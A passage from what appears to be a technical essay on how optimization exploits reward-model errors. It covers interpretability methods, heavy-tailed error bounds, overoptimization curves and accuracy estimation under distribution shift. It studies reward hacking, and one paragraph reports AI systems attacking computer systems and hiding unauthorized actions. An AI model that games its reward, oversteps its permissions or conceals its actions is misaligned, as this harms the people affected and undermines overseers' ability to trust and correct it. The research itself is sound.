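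Steel replies that researchers can often compare two mechanisms without studying both in full. They work out the mechanism in the animal and then compare only the steps at which animals and people are likely to differ. An early difference that matters must also affect later steps, so checking a late step can cover several earlier ones. One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison from molds that grow on nuts and grain. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. The liver turns aflatoxin into a compound that damages DNA, and mice neutralize this compound much better than rats do. Researchers could establish without giving anyone aflatoxin that people are more like rats in this respect, which makes rats the better guide.

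The circularity is not a serious problem for the network itself, because developers can run a reward model on any answer and examine its internal activity to check whether an account of how it computes its score still holds. It is much more of a problem for the target. To find out whether people value the same features in the new answers, it seems that a developer must ask people to judge them, and the developer can then use those judgements to compute the gap between proxy and target directly.

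Steel's reply sometimes helps here. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to answers that cite sources, and nearly all the sources in the validated answers were real. A developer could check whether the sources in the new answers exist, which takes less work than judging the answers in full. If many were invented, the score would no longer be a good guide to the answers' quality. But this works only for differences that someone thinks to look for. Toxicologists knew which steps in the liver to compare, but nobody knows in advance how an optimizer's answers will differ from earlier ones. Checking a late step doesn't help much either, because the last step of human judgement is the verdict, which the developer hoped to avoid collecting.

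### A plausible mechanism that failed

In the 1980s, many doctors trusted a proxy because they thought they understood the mechanism. After a heart attack, patients who have many extra beats from the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, are more likely to die suddenly, and these beats can set off a fatal rhythm. The doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the beats, such as encainide and flecainide, to prevent sudden death.

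The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this worked. The researchers first gave patients a drug, and they admitted to the main comparison only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then assigned these patients at random to the drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported the deaths over an average of ten months:

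| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as expected, but more than doubled the death rate. They work by slowing electrical signals in the heart, and in a damaged heart this slowing can help start a fatal rhythm. The account was right about how the drugs affected the extra beats but left out effects that mattered more. Extra beats may also have predicted death partly because both came from the same damaged tissue, which the drugs did not repair.

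Here the extra beats were the proxy, survival was the target, and the drugs optimized the proxy. The researchers found the problem by counting deaths. Monitoring the beats could not have revealed it, because by that measure the treatment was working.

Mechanistic reasoning still has some value despite this failure. Doctors also had a plausible mechanism by which lowering blood pressure would prevent strokes, and trials confirmed that it does. But the case for suppressing extra heartbeats also looked sound until a trial showed it was wrong.

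### Splitting a score into contributions

In most reward models, a single linear layer, the reward head, replaces the layer that would predict the next token. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, uses this structure to split up scores. Every attention layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, and so does every MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Let h be the final vector at the last token, w the weight vector of the reward head and b a constant. Setting aside a final rescaling of h, the score is

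p = w·h + b = w·h₀ + Σ (w·aₗ + w·fₗ) + b

where h₀ is the token's initial vector, and aₗ and fₗ are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP in layer l. Each term is one component's direct contribution to the score, and finding these terms is called attribution.

Nadaf examined two reward models with about 8 billion parameters each, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, on about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected answers per model. Each model has 64 components, two in each of its 32 layers. In every category the paper reports, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs.

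A large contribution doesn't show that the score depends on the component in the way one might think. Activation patching tests this by intervention. The researcher runs the model on the preferred answer but replaces one component's output with its output on the rejected answer, lets the later layers recompute, and records the change in score. If attribution identified the components that matter most, the two methods should rank them similarly. Nadaf compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones:

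| Category of the pair | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

These correlations come from only three pairs per model, one for each category, because patching every component takes about half an hour per pair. The averages are therefore very uncertain, but none of the six correlations suggests that attribution predicts the effects of patching well.

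On the helpfulness pair, the last MLP in Skywork-Reward had the largest direct contribution, 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect. The first MLP's contribution was unremarkable, but patching it changed the score by 30.3 points. Nadaf's explanation is that other components can compensate for a late MLP, but nothing can restore what the early layers supply.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because no layer follows the last MLP to compensate for it. A more likely reason is that the last MLP adds about the same amount to both answers' scores, so exchanging its outputs changes little. The large effect of the first MLP is also hard to interpret, because every later layer depends on it, so replacing its output is almost like replacing the text. The scores of preferred and rejected answers in this category differ by 6.4 points on average, so a change of 30 points suggests that patching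 put the network into a state that ordinary answers would not produce.

Nadaf also looked for directions in the network's activations that correspond to concepts, by comparing answers that differ in one quality, such as how confident they sound. Adding the "confidence" direction to Skywork-Reward's running vector raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, and adding the "hedging" direction raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, so at least one of these directions probably represents something other than its label. In a separate test on two pairs of answers, the model scored the more confident versions lower, whereas a developer relying on the confidence direction's label alone would have expected it to score them higher.

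### Putting names to features

Individual components of a network usually do many things at once, so researchers try to break the activations down further with a sparse autoencoder. This second network is trained to reproduce each activation vector as closely as possible by combining a few features out of many thousands. Researchers then label each feature by reading texts that activate it, or by having a language model read them.

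Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the autoencoder into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama-3 language model, converts the last token's activations into feature strengths zᵢ, and computes the score as

p = Σ wᵢ·zᵢ

The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model with 7.5 billion parameters. So making the last step of the computation transparent does not necessarily make a reward model less accurate.

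Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could control SARM through its features by multiplying the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for everything else. Much of this follows from the formula, since changing wᵢ cannot affect an answer for which zᵢ is zero. But the experiment also shows that this feature was active mainly in the preferred answers to safety prompts in that dataset.

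The labels are much less exact than the formula. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "Ethical considerations". The texts that activate it include a warning against asking for sensitive information by email, but also a stock phrase inviting the user to ask further questions. If the stock phrase is enough to activate the feature, an answer could earn points for ethics just by ending politely. To rule this out, a developer would have to know how the network computes zᵢ, which it does through sixteen transformer layers that nobody has explained.

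Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, train a sparse autoencoder on existing safety reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. For each feature, they add up its activity over all the preferred answers (h⁺) and all the rejected answers (h⁻), and compute

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then rated how relevant the features with the largest positive or negative s were to safety, and the researchers kept 32. In a check on 500 features, its ratings matched human ratings exactly more than 80% of the time.

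The researchers used these features to find the training pairs that most favored safe behavior, reversed the labels on a small share of them, and trained new reward models. The new models scored much lower on safety tests but about the same on ordinary chat. This is good evidence that the features track something relevant to safety in these data.

The labels can still mislead. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its s is +0.59, so by the formula it is more active in the preferred answers, normally the safer ones, whereas someone who trusted the label would expect it to mark bad answers. Perhaps the feature responds to harmful subjects generally, including in refusals that mention them.

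Features can also change when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five small language models, none of them reward models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewriting a sentence. In the layer that changed most, replacing one word with a synonym left about 9 to 15 of the 20 in place, depending on the model. After a full paraphrase, only about 2 to 10 remained. In one example, features for growing a pathogen were replaced by features for workplace culture, although the request still meant the same thing.

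This result may partly reflect the models' own instability. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of the one-word replacements, so its internal activity presumably changed too. Either way, a developer could not assume that an explanation based on features in one set of texts would still hold for paraphrases, let alone for the texts an optimizer finds.

### Testing explanations by rewriting answers

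Another approach is to explain a reward model's preferences in ordinary language and test the explanations against its scores. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to read two answers to the same prompt and propose behaviors, such as answering the question directly, that might explain why the reward model scored one higher.

To test an explanation, another language model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. During training, the explainer learns to prefer explanations that pass. The final tests used 300 new pairs of answers, with three explanations for each:

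| Source of the explanations | Share that passed in both directions |
|---|---|
| RewardExplainer | 38–48% |
| GPT-4o | 35–38% |
| Earlier method with a fixed list of attributes | 19–23% |

The ranges cover three reward models and, for RewardExplainer, three language models trained as the explainer.

Most of the explanations therefore failed at least one test, even after training. Some of the failures, and some of the passes, may be due to poor edits, since adding a friendly tone can easily change the content too.

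The tests also measure only the direction of the effect. If adding numbered steps raises one answer's score by 0.01 and another's by 5, the explanation can pass on both, although a usable prediction m would have to distinguish them. He and colleagues also found that, in 82–92% of cases, a judge could tell from the explanation which answer the reward model preferred. This is higher than for the other methods, but the explainer already had the reward model's preference for each pair, so the result doesn't show how well the explanations would predict scores for new kinds of answers.

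### Proofs about a network's behavior

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an understanding of how a network works to shorten such proofs. The researchers trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head, no MLPs and about 8,300 parameters, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

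They found that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, roughly 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest number in the list usually dominates the output.

The simplest proof of a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If a list contains several different small numbers, the network will answer correctly on it as long as it answers correctly on every list made by replacing those numbers with copies of one of them. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three distinct numbers. Even shorter proofs use the rest of the mechanism and assume the worst case for every part of the network that the mechanism doesn't explain.

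| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average | Arithmetic operations, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check lists with at most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |

The guaranteed accuracy falls because the proof has to allow for the worst combination of small unexplained errors. In a real network these errors mostly cancel, but the proof can't rely on that unless someone can explain why. In one version of the proof, allowing for the worst combination lowered the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up, and they suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases. Such guarantees might be enough for average performance, but an optimizer looks for unusual cases, including inputs for which the errors reinforce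 each other.

A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% also leaves room for almost 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof doesn't identify them.

The Skywork and ArmoRM models have about a million times as many parameters as these networks. Researchers have so far written the proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the difficulty of writing them the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper explores deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Automating the work would help, but researchers would still have to deal with the unexplained errors.

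Even if a developer could produce such proofs for a network of any size, they would have no formula for human judgement to compare a reward model's score with. Gross and colleagues could prove that their networks were accurate because the target, the largest of four numbers, is given by a formula that a program can evaluate on any input. For a reward model, one could prove that its score never differs from the account's prediction by more than 0.1, or that adding a stock phrase never raises the score. Such theorems would be useful, but they concern only p and m, so they don't show that the score matches human judgement.

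*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works with real language models of up to 3 billion parameters but guarantees much less. The method replaces a transformer's blocks with explicit copies and issues a certificate of how closely each copy matches the original, which anyone can check by rerunning the computation. A version of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) made entirely of copied blocks predicted text as well as the original on ten test prompts.

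The copies have the same structure and weights as the original blocks, so the close match shows that the software copies accurately but doesn't explain what the blocks do. The certificates also apply only to the tested prompts, and Andric states that they are not guarantees about unseen inputs. A computer-checked theorem extends them to all inputs, but only if the copying errors and the blocks' Lipschitz constants have known limits everywhere, and the layerwise Lipschitz bounds are again far too large to be useful.

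Other certificates cover a neighborhood around one input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about a transformer's attention, such as which tokens receive the most, for every small change to the input within a set limit. Ladner and Althoff bound how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from the original activations when synonyms replace the words of a sentence. By training the autoencoder for this purpose, they lowered the bound for one layer of GPT-2 by about 90%, but they could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only 2 or 3 of its 20 most active features. These certificates could support an account of the network near a validated answer, but an optimized policy may produce answers far from every validated one.

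### Finding flaws without a full account

In December 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced new priorities for its interpretability team. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain.

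The other reasons concern present needs. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know why. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs may miss problems. Methods that translate a model's internal activity into text are proving more feasible than complete explanations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such method. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

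Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams had strong reasons to want complete explanations and considerable resources to look for them, so developers should not plan on a complete account of a large reward model soon. These decisions do not show that such an account is impossible, and neither announcement is specifically about reward models, whose single output may make them easier to explain.

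A partial account can still expose a flaw, because one clear example is enough. If an explanation suggests that a reward model favors padding, a developer can pad some answers, rescore them and ask people whether the padded versions are better. If the scores rise but people don't think the answers improved, the model has a flaw, whether or not the rest of the explanation is right.

He and colleagues did something similar with a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. From explanations for 50 pairs of answers, they identified six suspicious tendencies, including a preference for padding, polished language and repeating details the user had supplied. They then added these features to rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better ones. Its accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it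 to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on the explanations. A second test, of biases in judging, provides better evidence that the explanations helped. Accuracy on that test rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% after training on the ordinary data.

An account that explains most of the score for most answers is not enough for a warrant, because it could still miss the rare, overrated kind of response that strong optimization makes common. The developer could catch this by comparing p with m on the new outputs, but only if the account gives a definite prediction for each answer, which feature labels and explanations such as "favors direct answers" do not.

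A search that finds no flaws is also some evidence that a reward model is sound, and a better search gives stronger evidence. Developers could measure the search's quality by training flaws into a reward model and counting how many a separate team finds. If the team found nine out of ten, its failure to find any in the real model would be somewhat reassuring. But somebody had to think of the planted flaws, so they may be easier to find than those an optimizer would discover. Repairing a flaw also changes the network's weights, so developers would have to check whether earlier findings still hold for the repaired model.

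## Regularities in the error: thin tails and stable trends

An insurer can't predict which houses will burn down, but can still set premiums because the number of fires changes little from year to year. A developer who can't explain a reward model's scores might likewise rely on a statistical pattern in its errors. The number of fires would stop being stable if owners began burning their houses for the insurance money, and optimizing against a proxy can similarly disrupt the pattern in its errors.

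### What a small KL divergence can buy

The usual penalty for moving away from the base model is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and a base distribution Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·ln(P(x)/Q(x))

This is the logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability has changed, averaged over the new policy's outputs and measured in nats. For best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 0.19 for n = 2 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

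*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL limit protects the target depends on the tail of the error, meaning how fast the probability of an error above z falls as z grows. The tail is heavy if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−sz) with s > 0, and light otherwise, as in the normal distribution.

Suppose the probability of an error above z is z^(−2), for z of at least 1. Errors above one million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². Now suppose a new policy produces the answers with those errors with a total probability of 0.001 and makes all other answers slightly less likely. Its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.020 nats, roughly a tenth of the divergence from picking the better of two samples. But the mean proxy score rises by at least about 1,000, because one answer in a thousand now has an error above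 a million. If the errors are unrelated to true value, the answers are on average no better than before.

Further into the tail, an even smaller KL divergence is enough. Moving a probability of one in a million onto errors above a billion also raises the mean by about 1,000 or more, with a divergence of less than 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed error, for any mean score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that score within that limit. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.028 nats can raise the mean error by at most √(2 × 0.028), or about 0.24.

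The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think other outcomes are more likely in ordinary training. A bounded reward also rules out the runaway case, but clipping a reward can misrepresent what people want. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

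### Why the errors must also be independent

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, a KL penalty works well. The factor exp(p/β) in the tilt formula then splits into one part for the true value and one for the gap:

exp(p/β) = exp(t/β) × exp(gap/β)

When errors are independent, the second factor changes their distribution but leaves the distribution of true values the same as under a perfect proxy. (If the errors have a heavy upper tail, the average of the second factor is infinite and the formula breaks down.) Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value then grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided true values have no upper limit.

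Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers worth between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other answers get no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. But an answer worth 1 scores at least 10 if its error is 9 or more, which is 4.5 standard deviations and happens about three times in a million, while an answer worth 10 or more occurs about once in 10²³. Nearly all answers with very high scores are therefore worth no more than 1.

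Something like this probably happens in real reward models. Gao and colleagues show that if value and error are independent and normal, the expected true value always rises with the proxy score. In their experiments, the true value rose and then fell, so at least one of those assumptions was false. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in other reward models, suspect that the errors depend on the value. This seems plausible, since a reward model is likely to be least reliable on strange answers, and most strange answers are bad.

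### Tails that a sample has not reached

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see how heavy the tails are in practice. One model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the other, Starling, had 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

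They also searched for high-scoring token sequences directly. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Such a policy would raise the mean score by less than 0.03. In the heavy-tailed example, by contrast, a small KL divergence was enough for an enormous gain.

These results are reassuring about the answers the researchers reached. But suppose one answer in a million draws its error from the z^(−2) distribution and all the others have normal errors. A sample of 16,000 would have a 98% chance of containing none of those rare answers, and its errors would then look normal. An optimizer could still move a probability of 0.001 onto errors above a million with a KL divergence of less than 0.042 nats. Making the tail a million times rarer adds only 0.014 nats to this bound, because the bound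 depends on the logarithm of the tail's probability. Fitting a curve to the largest observed scores doesn't solve this, since it assumes that the same curve continues beyond them.

The measurements are also of the proxy's scores, not of the gap between those scores and the true values. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce such scores only if heavy tails in the true value cancelled them. This is reasonable for the upper tail, which matters most under optimization, but measuring scores would not reveal an answer with an ordinary score and a disastrous true value.

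Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also trained a policy to attack one of these models by searching for token sequences that it scored highly, whether or not the text made sense. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail, while a second reward model's scores for the same outputs first rose and then fell. The experiment did not measure the tail under the base policy, which is the tail the theorem concerns, but the attack found high scores that ordinary sampling would probably miss.

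Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average probability ratio, whereas KL is the average of the logarithm. In the z^(−2) example, the ratio is a billion on 0.1% of the outputs, so its average is about a million and the order-2 divergence is 13.8 nats, compared with 0.020 for KL. The optimal policy under this penalty weights answers in proportion to how far their scores exceed a threshold, rather than exponentially.

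In tests where scores were raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power to make the reward heavy-tailed, the rating from a stronger reward model collapsed under a KL penalty but mostly leveled off under Rényi penalties. The guarantee for Rényi penalties limits how far the proxy score can rise, so it doesn't imply that the target improves. It also assumes that, up to scaling, the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−z^θ) for some positive θ. This is a weaker assumption than the KL penalty needs, but it still excludes tails like z^(−2).

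### Overoptimization curves

A different approach is to measure how true value changes as optimization proceeds, and to extend the trend. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022 with their gold reward model. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed

- **Best-of-n:** d·(a − b·d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d·(a − b·ln d)

Here a describes the initial benefit, and b describes how quickly overoptimization erodes it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

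The researchers chose these formulas by trying several, so a good fit is weak evidence. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Measured in d, this is a short extrapolation, from 2.4 to 3.2. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the reward model's size, so results from small reward models helped predict the peak for larger ones.

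Later work has explained part of the pattern. Aouad and colleagues model true values as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ and prove that

gain in true value ≤ σ·√(2·min{KL, ln(1 + 2qM)})

where M is the number of comparisons and q is the chance that a given response is a relevant answer to a new prompt. The KL term matches the early rise in proportion to d. The other term adds something Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly, the effect of the amount of data. With 300,000 comparisons and q = 1, the gain can't grow after about 13 nats. This is only an upper limit, so it explains why gains level off but not why they reverse.

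In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a curve in √(log M) explained 95–99% of the variation in peak gold score. It fitted better than log M for the larger reward models, but the two fitted about equally well for the smallest. The curves diverge outside the data. If both pass through the same results at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then going from 300,000 to 3 billion comparisons would add 1.1 times the earlier improvement under √(log M) and 1.5 times under log M. They leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

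All these curves describe the gold score, so the researchers had to measure it to fit them. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score's peak to choose the best n for each reward model. The proxy's own curve is a poor substitute because it keeps rising while the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues also failed to find a formula that fitted the proxy scores well.

A developer could ask people to judge outputs early in training and extrapolate from their judgments, but small measurement errors can shift the predicted peak considerably. Suppose the true gain is measured as 0.9 at d = 1 and 1.6 at d = 2. The best-of-n formula then gives a = 1 and b = 0.1, which puts the peak at d = 5, or 25 nats. If the second measurement had been 1.5, the peak would be at d = 3.5, or about 12 nats. If 1.5 was the correct value, a developer who relied on 1.6 would optimize to about twice the best KL divergence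 and lose about 18% of the peak gain.

The curve also depends on the training method, not only on the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. In their setting, a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, but in later work gradient regularization did better than a KL penalty in several tasks. A curve fitted with one training method is therefore of little use for predicting the results of another.

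### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Miller and colleagues documented a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line in 2021. If you plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often fall close to a straight line, once both axes are stretched near 0% and 100%. You could use the line to predict a model's accuracy under the shift, but finding the line requires labels from the shifted data. Some estimators build on this pattern without needing those labels.

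Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this for neural networks. Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, so anyone can compute it without labels. When accuracy falls on a line, agreement between pairs of models usually falls on nearly the same line. The method has three steps:

1. Measure how often pairs of models agree on the familiar data and on the shifted data.
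2. Fit a line to these pairs of numbers.
3. Use that line to convert each model's accuracy on familiar data into a prediction for the shifted data.

On CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to resemble an older set, the agreement line predicts that a model with 95% accuracy on the old photographs will get 88.6% on the new ones, while the line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%. Where the pattern held, the average error was 2 percentage points or less. The pattern failed on tissue images (Camelyon17) and wildlife photographs (iWildCam), but there the agreement points didn't form a clear line either, so a user would have had some warning. Baek and colleagues have no full explanation for the pattern, and no method can work for every possible shift.

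*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten estimators on 29 shifted datasets. The table shows how well two of them ranked models by true accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one. The confidence-threshold method uses labeled data to find a confidence cutoff, then estimates accuracy as the share of new inputs above it.

| Shifted data | What changed | Agreement | Confidence threshold |
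|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs collected in the same way | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions such as fog | 0.991 | 0.951 |
| ObjectNet | Unusual viewpoints | 0.973 | 0.794 |
| iWildCam | New camera locations | 0.508 | 0.669 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an earlier model misclassified | 0.197 | 0.503 |
| CelebA | Mostly blond men, who were rare in training | 0.162 | 0.392 |
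| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from another source | −0.637 | 0.296 |

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that the confidence method estimates accuracy correctly for a linear classifier when only the strength of a misleading correlation changes. On CelebA, models that had learned to associate blond hair with women confidently misclassified blond men, which suggests how the method can fail in practice.

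Newer estimators have not removed these limits. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's raw outputs instead of its confidence and learns which regions of output space contain correct predictions. For outputs far from every learned region, it assumes accuracy no better than chance. On one set of product reviews, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of about 1 percentage point, compared with 5.9 for the confidence threshold. On artificially corrupted photographs, it did worse than the threshold. For blood-cell images, *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) found that agreement-based scores correlated at 0.88 with true performance, compared with 0.27 for accuracy on the original images. But it tested those scores only with balanced cell types, and another label-free score that did equally well there failed when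 the mix was skewed.

The line can also slope downward. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), noisy labels and misleading features together made models that were more accurate on familiar data less accurate on shifted data. On satellite images, this happened when models fitted the noisy labels completely, and stopping training earlier prevented it. Preference labels are noisy too. When Aouad and colleagues simulated annotators with the Bradley–Terry model, about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

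### Errors that models share

A developer could apply the agreement method to reward models by training several of them and checking how often they prefer the same answer in new pairs. This would expose errors that only one model makes, but not errors they all make.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured shared errors among 15 language models that judged whether statements were true. Two models that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false statements would both accept 0.5% of them if their errors were independent, and 5% if their errors overlapped as much as possible. In the worst case found, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors but hardly changed how often they were wrong together.

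Checking models for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", both have made a mistake. But if both accept only the false statement, neither contradicts itself and the check misses the error. The check would never detect errors in reward models that give each answer a single score, because such models can't rank answer A above answer B and also B above A.

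### When an optimizer chooses the inputs

A new camera or hospital changes the inputs for reasons unrelated to a model's mistakes. An optimizer selects inputs by their proxy score, so it favors those whose scores far exceed their true value. This happens even when the errors are harmless. If value and error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, the error averages zero over ordinary answers, but the best-scoring answer out of 10,000 has an expected score of about 5.4, and half of that is error.

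ImageNet-A is the closest case in the table, because its collectors kept photographs that a model had misclassified. Agreement ranked the same 109 models almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2 but poorly on ImageNet-A. One estimator, which checks whether predictions stay the same after small changes to the image, still achieved 0.818 on ImageNet-A, so this kind of selection doesn't make every method fail. But the collectors filtered existing photographs once, whereas a language model in training can write new answers and adapt to the reward model thousands of times.

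Agreement between reward models should therefore become less informative under optimization. If a developer optimizes against one model, a second model may reveal some of the errors, but rewarding agreement between the two as well makes training favor the errors they share. An accuracy estimate is an average, so it could remain high even if the few answers with the best scores are all wrong.

The overoptimization curves have better support here, because Gao and colleagues measured them while an optimizer was choosing the outputs. If human judgements at several stages of a training run follow such a curve, we can reasonably expect the curve to hold a little further in the same run. We have much less reason to expect this after the policy starts producing a new kind of answer, because the judgements collected so far contain no examples of it.

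## Which assumptions can be tested

An assumption is refutable if obtainable data could show that it is false, and confirmable if obtainable data could show that it is true. For example, a developer might assume that a training run will keep following its overoptimization curve. A few hundred human judgements from later in the run could refute this assumption but not confirm it, because the run may leave the curve at the next step. Most assumptions that could justify trusting a reward model are refutable at best.

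Whether an assumption can be tested depends mainly on its logical form. "Changing one word never moves the target by more than 2 points" is a claim about every pair of answers that differ by one word. One pair can refute it, but people could not judge enough pairs to confirm it. "The target has a finite norm" means only that some bound exists, so no data can refute it, because the bound could always be higher than the data require. Claims about the proxy are easier to establish. The proxy is a program, so a proof from its weights can cover inputs that nobody has tried, whereas nobody can write such a proof about human judgement.

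Refuting an assumption is also harder in practice than in logic. Votes are noisy, so one surprising pair of judgements may just be an annotator's mistake. And if two answers that count as close differ by 10 points, the developer can say the distance measure is wrong and keep the assumed slope.

### Checks that need no new judgements

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation methods by the test data they need. With labelled test data, researchers can measure a model's performance directly. With unlabelled data, they can try to predict performance, for example from the model's confidence. With no test data, they can only examine properties of the model or its training data, such as stability or flatness.

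A reward model's labels are judgements of the target, so measuring its performance directly requires new judgements. The other methods require only the proxy and perhaps some outputs, which a developer can generate by the million. These methods can expose an error only if the developer already assumes something about the target. For example, if the target is assumed to be Lipschitz, two outputs whose proxy scores differ by more than the Lipschitz bound allows show that at least one of the scores is wrong.

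In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg and colleagues prove that unlabelled data alone can't establish a classifier's accuracy on new data, however much of it there is. Suppose a tester knows the training distribution completely, including how likely each label is for each input, and knows exactly how common each input is in the new data. The tester can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data only if these facts, plus some assumption about what changed, leave a single possibility for how the new labels depend on the inputs.

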